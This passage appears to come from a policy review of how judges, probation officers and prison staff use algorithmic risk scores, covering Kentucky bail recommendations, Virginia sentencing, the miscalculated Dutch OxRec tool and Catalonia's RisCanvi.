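Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell which one changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels when the recommendation was introduced. Albright (2025) used this sequence as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysing about 131,000 cases from the 27 months in which the scoring stayed the same. She left out offences for which the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since those cases would have disappeared from the courts for reasons unrelated to bail.

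She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which carried the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the low and moderate groups, an increase of about half from their starting rate of 31 per cent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people on either side of a cut-off, whose scores were nearly the same. The table gives the difference in how often the two sides got release without money bail:

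| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (recommendation on one side only) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low or moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Even before the law, people just below the high-risk cut-off did better than people just above it. Those below had a milder label, and fewer of them had felony convictions. The law nearly doubled this gap, adding 6.2 percentage points. That increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation, equal to about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate among people with a score of 14.

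This estimate may be too high, because the law also made it compulsory to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. The lower row of the table helps to check this, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of that cut-off. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the level in about 80 per cent of cases. If so, new exposure to the label explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, and the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 50 per cent, and McKay's article repeats that figure.

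The range of 30 to 40 per cent is less precise than it looks. The data contain less than three months of cases from before the law, and the two-point change used to estimate the 80 per cent figure was not statistically significant. If judges had been hearing the level in only half of cases, the recommendation's effect could be as low as zero by the same calculation.

A separate check suggests that the effect is unlikely to be zero. Albright looked at people with a misdemeanour charge, a score of 0 and no criminal history. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

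Albright cites two studies that found similar effects in other systems. Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) is more directly about errors. It examined cases in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges imposed, which means that judges did not fully correct the errors.

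### Sharing the blame

Judges already knew the risk level on which the recommendation was based. Albright suggests that the recommendation still changed their decisions because it lowers the blame they face if a released person offends. Kentucky's judges are elected, and the public sees a mistake when a defendant released without money bail commits a crime, but nobody can show that a judge was wrong to demand money from a defendant who then stayed in jail. A judge who followed a recommendation from the legislature can say that the legislature shares the responsibility.

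In a made-up example, a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of getting into trouble if the judge releases him without money bail. She rates the harm of the resulting criticism at 10, so the expected harm of leniency is 2. Money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, a harm she rates at 3, so its expected harm is 1.5 and she requires it. If a recommendation reduces the harm of criticism from 10 to 6, the expected harm of leniency falls to 1.2, and she releases him without money bail even though her forecast of his behaviour is still 20 per cent.

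Lenient decisions rose even though judges already knew the risk level, which suggests that the new recommendation did more than inform them about risk. Concern about blame may explain the rise, but some judges may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason for overriding the recommendation, or felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's comparisons separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, but they cannot distinguish between these motives.

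Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. During recent bail reforms in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation can also increase blame, because a judge who releases someone against advice to detain him is open to more blame than if she had received no advice. In the mid-Atlantic city, more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining were released, even though judges might be expected to be especially reluctant to reject such advice. Most of those released had to pay money bail first, however, and a judge who has demanded money can still claim to have been strict.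 The result therefore fits the blame account better than it first appears to.

### The same advice, followed in some counties more than others

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also examined whether the recommendation helped Black and white defendants equally. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, judges released about 30 per cent of Black defendants and 31 per cent of white defendants without money bail before the law took effect. The recommendation raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for white defendants. The difference appeared even between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The April 2025 version leaves this analysis out.

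Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so some gap would have opened even if judges had followed every recommendation and required money bail from everyone else. Albright calculates that it would have been 3.3 points, but the actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference came from variation between judges, and relatively little from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Kentucky's Black population is concentrated in a few counties, and judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

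An invented example shows how this can happen. One judge hears 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the recommendation raises her rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another judge hears 40 white and 60 Black defendants, and his rate rises by 5 points for both groups. Each judge treats the two groups the same, but across both courts the rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and about 7 for Black defendants.

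On average, a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect it to give them less political protection. But racially mixed counties also tend to be more urban, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural. The judges' experience, past rates of misconduct and local crime did not explain the relationship. The evidence that judges responded differently from one another is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about why.

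This weakens the argument that a statewide tool will make justice more uniform. The checklist applied the same rules in every county, but judges were free to ignore its recommendation, and the places where they did so differed systematically from the rest.

### Release rates that fell back

Whether a defendant goes home depends only partly on whether the judge requires money bail. Many people pay it, and some of those released without it would have paid. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) was the first study of House Bill 463, and it used data on more than a million Kentucky cases. Stevenson found that the kind of bail judges set changed a lot, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges went back to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also became somewhat more common.

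The extra misconduct does not show that judges were wrong to follow the recommendation. Releasing more people usually leads to more missed court dates and crimes, and a legislature that wants fewer people in jail may accept that. But releases rose only slightly, so the law achieved much less of its purpose than the change in bail decisions suggests.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent can be consistent with Stevenson's result, because it is an average over the two years after the law, and an average can be large even if the effect is shrinking. The data end in July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA. The blame account doesn't obviously predict such a decline, since the law remained in force and judges could still point to it. Perhaps it protected them less than they had hoped once some of the people they released had offended. Judges may also have paid less attention to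 the recommendation once it was no longer new.

Stevenson found a regional pattern similar to Albright's. Judges with mostly white defendants became more lenient in their release decisions, and once she accounted for separate trends in each court circuit, the change in racial disparities disappeared.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. If someone convicted of such a felony would otherwise have gone to jail or prison but scored low enough, the tool recommended diversion, an alternative punishment such as probation. The judge could decline the recommendation.

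In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones. As in Dane County, these shifts largely offset each other, and the researchers detected no overall fall in incarceration or reoffending. The scores' influence weakened over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider this decline reassuring, because judges who were becoming dependent on a tool would follow it more over time.

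Judges often departed from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient treatment than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received longer sentences relative to its advice.

The leniency over age mostly benefited young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their age raises their risk scores. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they are less to blame. Better predictions would not remove this conflict, and a tool that gets much of its accuracy from age will have limited influence on sentences.

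The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify on such grounds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the disparity may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. Differences between the cases, such as facts about the offence missing from the records, could also contribute. Whatever the cause, the disparity arose when judges departed from the tool, so a study that tested only whether the scores were fair would not detect it.

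Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The true rise could be larger, because they assumed that the people judges locked up were no more likely to reoffend than released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this simulation tentative.

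### The same score for a richer and a poorer defendant

Court records rarely show whether a judge would have read the same score differently for another defendant. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested this in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* by asking 340 judges with sentencing experience to decide a written case. The case presented the defendant as either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and either included risk assessment information or left it out. Each judge read one of the four versions, chosen at random.

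The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one. Each judge read a randomly assigned version, so differences between the judges or between real cases cannot easily explain this result.

The score may have changed how the judges interpreted poverty. They may have seen a deprived background as a reason for sympathy when they had no score, but as a sign of danger when a score made them think mainly about whether the defendant would reoffend. This would resemble Green and Chen's finding that laypeople gave more weight to risk when they saw risk scores. It would also mean that a score can influence judges by changing how they interpret other facts about the defendant.

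The experiment used a single hypothetical offender, so the judges' decisions had no real consequences. It compared decisions made with and without risk information, whereas the researchers in Virginia observed judges departing from a recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that the same information can push judges in opposite directions, but it does not show how often this happens in court.

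### Pennsylvania's unused tool

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission spent years developing a risk tool for judges, despite strong public opposition. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal justice system after the tool came into use. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time".

Pruss argues that the lack of use was mainly due to how the courts and the commission worked, rather than to distrust of algorithms, which psychologists might call algorithm aversion. In response to its critics, the commission had reduced the tool's role. The final version mainly flagged people at unusually low or high risk and advised the judge to get more information about them, typically from a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's background. Counties had their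 own customs about when to order these reports, and where judges already ordered them routinely, the advice was redundant. The tool's output also did not reach judges reliably.

This failure differs from the overrides in Kentucky and Virginia, because judges who override a score have at least considered it. Many of the Pennsylvania judges ignored the tool's output because they thought it contained nothing worth considering. Judges can't catch errors in output they never read, but those errors will also do little harm while the judges ignore it.

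Interviews with 23 people cannot show how often judges across the state used the tool, and judges who say they ignored a form may have been influenced by it without noticing. Pruss's explanation is persuasive mainly because it is specific about the tool's design and the counties' routines.

Pennsylvania's parole board had a different experience with another tool, a random forest, which is a machine learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. It is the only advanced machine learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find among criminal risk tools in use. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (Berk, 2017) found that the forecasts did not appear to change how many prisoners the board released, but seemed to change which ones, and that rearrests fell. The comparison with the sentencing tool is loose because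 a parole board has a narrower task than a sentencing judge and focuses more on future risk.

### How modest are the effects?

Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies in *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements, and release*. Risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If courts lock up 50 per cent of people without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that they lock up about 39 per cent with one. If 30 per cent of people reoffend without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 means that about 27 per cent do with one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, but few policymakers would describe the reduction in incarceration that way.

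The poor quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Agencies often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to reduce incarceration, so researchers who simply compare outcomes before and after its adoption will attribute the whole change to the tool. In Kentucky, the bill that introduced the bail recommendation also required police to make fewer arrests for minor offences.

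In *Disparate impact of risk assessment instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently. They too complained of a shortage of good studies. Their result does not contradict what happened in Kentucky, where the racial gap depended on which counties followed the advice. A study of one court would miss such a gap, which can exist even if the tool and the judges in each court treat everyone alike.

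Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this literature and conclude that risk tools have had "at most, very modest" effects on judges' decisions, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They give particular weight to the null result from Dane County. Their review does not discuss Albright's study or Stevenson's work on Kentucky, so these are a useful test of its two conclusions.

The conclusion that the effects are modest partly holds. For people near the high-risk cut-off, Kentucky's recommendation changed about five or six decisions in 100, close to the shift of around six points in agreement that the PSA produced in Dane County and Utah. The increase of "30 to 40 per cent" sounds much larger because judges seldom released these people without money bail to begin with. But across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases the increase was about 15 points, which is hard to call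 very modest, even if a small part of it came from judges newly hearing the risk level. A recommendation that has the force of a legal default may influence judges more than a printout from a research trial, but the courts differed in too many other ways to be sure.

The Kentucky figures agree with the review on one point about over-reliance, that judges did not accept recommendations automatically. By a rough calculation, they still demanded money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. That is very far from the near-total agreement among prison and police officials in Spain.

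But the override rate alone does not measure how well judges resist errors, and Albright did not study what the defendants did after release. The findings on wrongly calculated sentencing guidelines are more informative, because the recommendations were definitely wrong and still affected sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the guidelines study as evidence of anchoring in judges, but do not connect it to their conclusion about over-reliance.

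If Albright is right about blame, judges trusting machines too much is only part of the problem. A judge who follows a recommendation to protect herself may do so even if she thinks it is wrong. Telling her how often the tool errs would do little to change her behaviour. She would probably care more about whether she would be held responsible if she followed the recommendation and the decision turned out badly.

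## A miscalculated reoffending score in Dutch probation

Probation software in the Netherlands miscalculated the risk of reoffending for about seven years without its users noticing. Probation officers had used the score, called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool), since 2018 when advising prosecutors and judges. In 2025 government inspectors compared the software with the published formula and found that it had never worked as its developers intended. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security described the faults in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

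### From thirteen answers to a percentage

To prepare advice, a Dutch probation officer interviews the client, collects records and completes a questionnaire on matters such as housing, debts and addiction. The officer then answers 13 multiple-choice questions for OxRec, which estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For any offence within two years, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and above 50 per cent as high. The result goes into the report for the court. Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention it.

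Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and a formula turns the total into a percentage. Researchers at Oxford University derived the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether this makes OxRec an AI system under the EU AI Act. The Inspectorate believes it does, but the probation services disagree.

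Before the launch, the developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people. It ranked them less accurately than it had ranked the Swedish prisoners (an AUC of 0.68, against 0.75) and substantially overestimated their risk. The developers corrected the overestimate by lowering everyone's result by the same factor, but did not recalculate the formula's weights from the Dutch data.

### What the inspectors found in the code

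The inspectors read the program code, its design document and the record of past versions, and compared them with the published studies. They found three faults that had been there since 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This made the risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people who had been detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people ended up with the right one by accident.
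- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the forecast of general reoffending, which made the risk of drug users too low.

The wrong drug weight by itself probably changed scores only slightly. In a Cox model, someone whose risk would be 30 per cent without drug misuse should score about 47 per cent with it, but scores about 45 per cent with the wrong weight.

Other problems came from decisions about how to adapt the tool. The original version included severe mental illness, such as psychosis, as a factor. The Dutch data did not record this, so the Dutch version scored every client as having no such illness and underestimated the risk of those who did. To avoid discrimination, it also left out clients' migration background, but it gave every client 30.75 per cent of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. Such an average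 may work for estimating how many people in a large group will reoffend, but it produces errors for individuals.

The Dutch services also defined 11 of the 13 factors differently from the Swedish study. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

### Was a quarter of the advice wrong?

The full report does not support the claim in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. The inspectors calculated the risk for all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, with and without the faults, rather than recalculating the scores of real clients.

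| Effect of the faults, across all combinations | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

Every combination counts equally in this table, no matter how many clients have it. The share of real reports with the wrong category for general reoffending could therefore be higher or lower than the 21 per cent of combinations that were wrong.

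The claim that the errors mostly made the estimated risk too low is uncertain for the same reason. The faults lowered the percentage for general reoffending in 75 per cent of combinations. But three of OxRec's four answers about time in detention are for terms of six months or more, and the swap made the estimates for these prisoners too low. If the simulation gave the four answers equal weight, such prisoners made up three-quarters of its simulated clients. Many real clients are suspects or people who never went to prison, and if they are the majority, overestimates may have been more common in practice.

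The table also does not show how often OxRec predicted correctly, because it compares the faulty calculation with the intended one. The intended calculation would itself have put many people who did not reoffend in the high category. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) nevertheless reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".

### What probation officers were told

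The services told officers in their training material that OxRec supported their judgement and did not replace it, and that they could depart from its score if they gave reasons. But officers also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

That comparison was unfair to the officers. Research finds that tools predict better on average than people who judge without a structured method, but Dutch officers used a structured questionnaire. In the American experiments, even laypeople given a few facts about each defendant predicted better than a coin flip.

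The podcast also suggested that if OxRec gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the officer should check whether the percentage was within one or two points of the medium band and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. In the inspectors' simulation, the software's average error for general reoffending was about five points.

The software showed the OxRec result and then immediately prompted officers for their final judgement, which could encourage anchoring. Officers saw the percentage but not the weights behind it, so they could not tell which answers had raised it. For men accused or convicted of sexual offences, they also used three other tools that displayed the points for every answer. The inspectors found no errors in the code for those three tools, though it did not calculate the combined score that the manuals require.

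In 2023 and 2024, the officer's final judgement matched OxRec in 78 per cent of cases, so officers departed from it roughly 9,600 times a year. Nobody recorded what officers thought before they saw the score, and the Inspectorate does not report whether they departed more often from the scores that were badly wrong.

The inspectors interviewed only five officers, who described OxRec's influence in different ways. Officers said that it counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking, and could settle doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to justify the whole assessment and could depart from the score. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the client's criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgements, but did not find the score decisive.

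### The warning in 2020

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. One of its 13 factors is a score for the client's neighbourhood, and people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. His warning did not concern the swapped formulas, which nobody had discovered yet.

Before the miscalculation was discovered, the minister, Sander Dekker, answered a member of parliament's written questions about the algorithm in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020). He wrote that the neighbourhood score reflected socio-economic status, not ethnicity, and made the forecasts more reliable. He also said that the probation services had insight into the algorithm because its developers had published their methods, and that its accuracy was in the normal range for such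 tools.

By then the services had been running the wrong formulas for two years. Anyone could learn from the published studies how OxRec was supposed to work, but not what the services' own software was doing. The accuracy figures came from the developers' test of the formula, so they did not describe the scores officers were using.

The probation services said that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, which makes it hard to argue that the tool needed it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and allows their use only under strict conditions. The inspectors found that the services had not met these conditions and had taken no steps since 2020 to measure or reduce possible discrimination. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, said that her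 organisation had taken the warning "very seriously" but that there had been enough scientific evidence for using both factors (DutchNews.nl).

### A "mirror" for professional judgement

The inspectors told the services and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. A member of parliament asked why they had not stopped using OxRec sooner. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that the change affected many officers and that new working arrangements took time to prepare.

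The ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives the services' defence that OxRec was not decisive and served as a "mirror" against which officers tested a judgement they had already formed. The letter expresses regret about the wrong categories but says nobody can establish afterwards whether they led to different advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed.

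The defence is partly right, since officers departed from the score in about a fifth of cases. But officers are supposed to reconsider when their own assessment differs from the score. If the officer was right and the score is wrong, reconsidering can only make the advice worse. In the same way, many mock jurors who had judged a case correctly made worse judgements after seeing a wrong AI rating.

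Westerik said she could not rule out that courts had released people too early or given them longer sentences because of the faults, but she thought it very unlikely. Van Bruggen was asked about people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy sentence because of an algorithm, and answered that no such cases were known (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). The lack of known cases is little reassurance if nobody can reconstruct how the scores affected individual cases. An internal ministry note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions on pretrial detention and punishment. The inspectors did not examine how far the scores had affected advice or judgments.

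The swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight arose in the services' own software, but the missing question about severe mental illness and the averaged migration weight came from the developers' Dutch validation.

During the suspension, officers rely on their structured questionnaire and have colleagues check their assessments. The services plan to bring OxRec back after verifying the software and investigating possible discrimination. In February 2026, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the government's Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in development" and stated that the services were repeating the Dutch validation. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

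### Why checking each case could not reveal the fault

Suppose OxRec gives a group of clients a 20 per cent risk when the true figure is 30 per cent. An officer with 25 such clients would expect 5 of them to reoffend based on the score, but the true expected number is 7.5. If eight reoffend, she has little reason to suspect the score, because a correct one would produce eight or more about 11 per cent of the time. If she reports a problem only at nine or more, which a correct score would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, she would miss the fault about two times in three.

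With 1,000 clients, the expected numbers are 200 and 300. Chance would rarely move the 200 by more than about 25, so 300 reoffenders would be a clear sign of error. Even an error of five percentage points, close to the average in the inspectors' simulation, would produce 250 reoffenders instead of 200. The services used OxRec about 1,000 times every eight or nine days, so they had more than enough cases to find the fault.

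The probation services did not periodically check the forecasts against new convictions. To do so, they would have needed to collect the outcomes, since officers often never learn whether a client reoffends. They would also have had to check prisoners and other clients separately. If 500 people get a score that is five points too low and another 500 get one that is five points too high, the predicted total of reoffenders will look about right. The AUC might not have revealed the swap either, because it depends only on how people are ranked, and a formula that raises or lowers everyone's risk in a group can leave their ranking unchanged.

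A programmer could have found the fault without waiting two years for outcomes, by entering invented clients and comparing the software's scores with scores calculated by hand from the published formula. A handful of test cases would probably have been enough, because the forecasts were off for every combination of answers. The inspectors concluded that the services had not built in enough software tests to detect the errors.

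A probation officer could not reasonably have done this during an ordinary case. The weights did not appear on the screen, and an officer who saw a score of 34 per cent could not tell that it should have been 39. Officers who followed the score were therefore not showing automation bias in the strict sense, because they had no accessible evidence that the calculation was wrong. They were better placed to correct for the omission of severe mental illness. An officer who knew that a client had psychosis could have raised her own estimate, provided she knew that OxRec ignored it. But the inspectors found that officers did not learn enough about how the tool worked to judge when it was less reliable.

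### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Reviewers do sometimes resist a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool used county records to score the risk to the child, but a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some inputs and show wrong scores for some families. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

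Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller describe the child's situation, and they could look up much of the family's history in the county's records. If the tool had missed several earlier reports about a family, for example, a worker who had just read those reports could see that a low score made no sense, even if she didn't know the software was faulty.

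The study did not assign the errors at random, and it compared the workers' decisions with a corrected score that was itself only a forecast. It is still good evidence that people can compensate for a miscalculation when they have independent information about the facts behind it. Dutch officers also knew a great deal about their clients, but OxRec's error was in the formula it applied, generally not in the facts they entered. They could not tell from a client's file what percentage the right formula would have given.

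A similar study may be possible in the Netherlands. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* says the services could have retrained OxRec with the data they had collected since 2018. If the services still have the original answers, researchers could recalculate real clients' scores and count how many clients were put in the wrong category. They could also test whether officers departed from incorrect scores more often than from correct ones. This would replace the estimate based on imaginary clients, though it would not show what an officer would have advised in a particular case.

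## Prison and police risk ratings in Spain

Prison staff in Catalonia seem to depart from their risk tool, RisCanvi, far less often than Dutch probation officers, who departed from their risk score in about a fifth of cases. RisCanvi has helped staff decide on treatment, temporary leave and parole since 2009. Telos, a magazine of the Telefónica foundation, cites a report in the newspaper La Vanguardia that professionals had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, a senior official, estimates that the result matches the staff's decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

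It is unclear exactly what the 3.2 per cent covers. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, counted about 175,000 ordinary evaluations from 2010 to 2021, nearly twice La Vanguardia's figure. Interviews with staff also suggest that much disagreement never appears in such counts.

### From 43 answers to a rating

RisCanvi rates five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A short version uses ten factors and gives a low or high rating. The full version uses 43 factors and adds a medium rating. Staff use the full version for violent offenders and for anyone the short version rates high on any risk, and they are supposed to repeat the evaluation every six months.

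Some of the formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. In the short version's formula for violence inside prison, a convicted prisoner starts at −3. A history of violence, misconduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem add 3 points each, and a lack of money adds 2. A score of 5 counts as high risk. A convicted prisoner with a violent past and no money scores 2, which is low, but if staff decide that he has also misbehaved in prison, his score rises to 5, which is high.

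A single answer can therefore decide the rating, and many answers are matters of judgement. In *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023), staff at two prisons described how they reach these answers. A lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker each enter evidence about their own share of the factors. A "validator", usually a manager, then decides which factors are present and approves the result. Under the official manual, the team should do this together, but nearly all the staff said that the validator did it alone because there was no time. One validator said that she did not know the prisoners.

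### Disagreement that leaves no override

The manual allows the team to correct a risk level but does not explain when or how. Officials at the prison service's headquarters told Alemán Aróstegui that a team whose clinical judgement differs from the result should change the level directly, by consensus, and give its reasons. One official thought that teams did this less often than they should.

Of the two validators she interviewed, one said she regularly raised and lowered risk levels, and the other said she rarely changed them and only ever raised them. One of them also said that when she disagreed with a result, she first looked for an answer she could revise so that the formula would give a different result. In the example above, deciding that the man has no real conduct problem changes his rating from high to low. A count of direct changes to the risk level would record such a revision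 as agreement with the algorithm.

Staff also keep ratings they think are wrong. All the team members said the result sometimes did not fit their view of the prisoner. Some didn't consider the rating important enough to correct, while others reasoned that if the answers were right, they had no grounds to change the result. Staff could keep a high rating and still recommend leave for the prisoner if they had a plan to manage the risk.

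A rating that staff leave unchanged can still influence a judge. Reports to the courts usually list the levels without explaining them, sometimes only as a string of letters. Only one of the three judges Alemán Aróstegui interviewed knew that staff could change a level. He reasoned that if a team recommended leave but had not lowered a high rating, he should give the rating some weight. He could therefore mistake a rating the team had ignored for its considered opinion.

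### What the 18 per cent figure means

AlgorithmWatch reports that more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Of the people the tool flagged, 18 per cent reoffended (its positive predictive value). The data come from an official 2014 report, in which "flagged" apparently means rated medium or high risk. According to Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, the study included only 410 prisoners with a full evaluation.

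In the same data, the tool flagged 77 per cent of those who reoffended and gave a low rating to 57 per cent of those who did not. Together, the three percentages imply that about 11 in 100 reoffended:

| Out of 100 prisoners | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high rating | 8 | 38 |
| Low rating | 3 | 51 |

Most flagged prisoners did not reoffend, largely because reoffending was rare, but they were still nearly four times as likely to reoffend as those with low ratings. The ratings therefore have some predictive value, but a medium or high rating is a weak reason, on its own, to refuse someone leave. The estimates are also imprecise. The study included only about 45 reoffenders, so the 77 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

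Published accounts have confused these percentages. AlgorithmWatch describes the 77 per cent as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, and Eticas writes that 42.7 per cent of flagged prisoners did not. Neither can be true if 82 per cent of flagged prisoners did not reoffend. The 42.7 per cent is probably the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged, since 57 per cent of non-reoffenders had low ratings.

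Dribia used newer data, on people who left prison in 2015, and counted only a high rating as a flag. The full version gave a high rating to 28 per cent of those who later committed a violent crime and to 10 per cent of those who did not. Since about 7 per cent reoffended violently, roughly 17 per cent of high ratings were followed by a violent crime. For reoffending in general, which was much more common, the same calculation gives about 55 per cent. This percentage, called the predictive value, depends heavily on how common the predicted behaviour is, so it is a poor way to compare tools.

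The tool's misses may be a bigger problem. Of the people who went on to commit a violent crime, 72 per cent had a low or medium risk rating.

### An old formula and a promised update

In Dribia's audit, RisCanvi had an AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, which is ordinary for such tools. It was much worse at predicting who would break the terms of a sentence. The short version had an AUC of 0.57 for this and gave a high rating to none of the people who did so.

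Part of the problem is that the formulas are old. For three of the five risks, the software still used weights experts chose in 2010. The code had no documentation of its own, and any change depended on one outside consultant. Dribia also found that the software used a cut-off of 0.97 for one rating where the design papers gave 3.20. Dribia recommended checking the tool's accuracy at least every six months and replacing the formulas, or at least revising the cut-offs.

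Eticas had published a more critical audit, based on data from 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, replied that the algorithm had changed substantially since then (Euronews, 2024). He was only partly right, because the formula for violent reoffending had not changed. Dribia found no serious discrimination in the full version, although the short version made more errors about foreigners when predicting reoffending.

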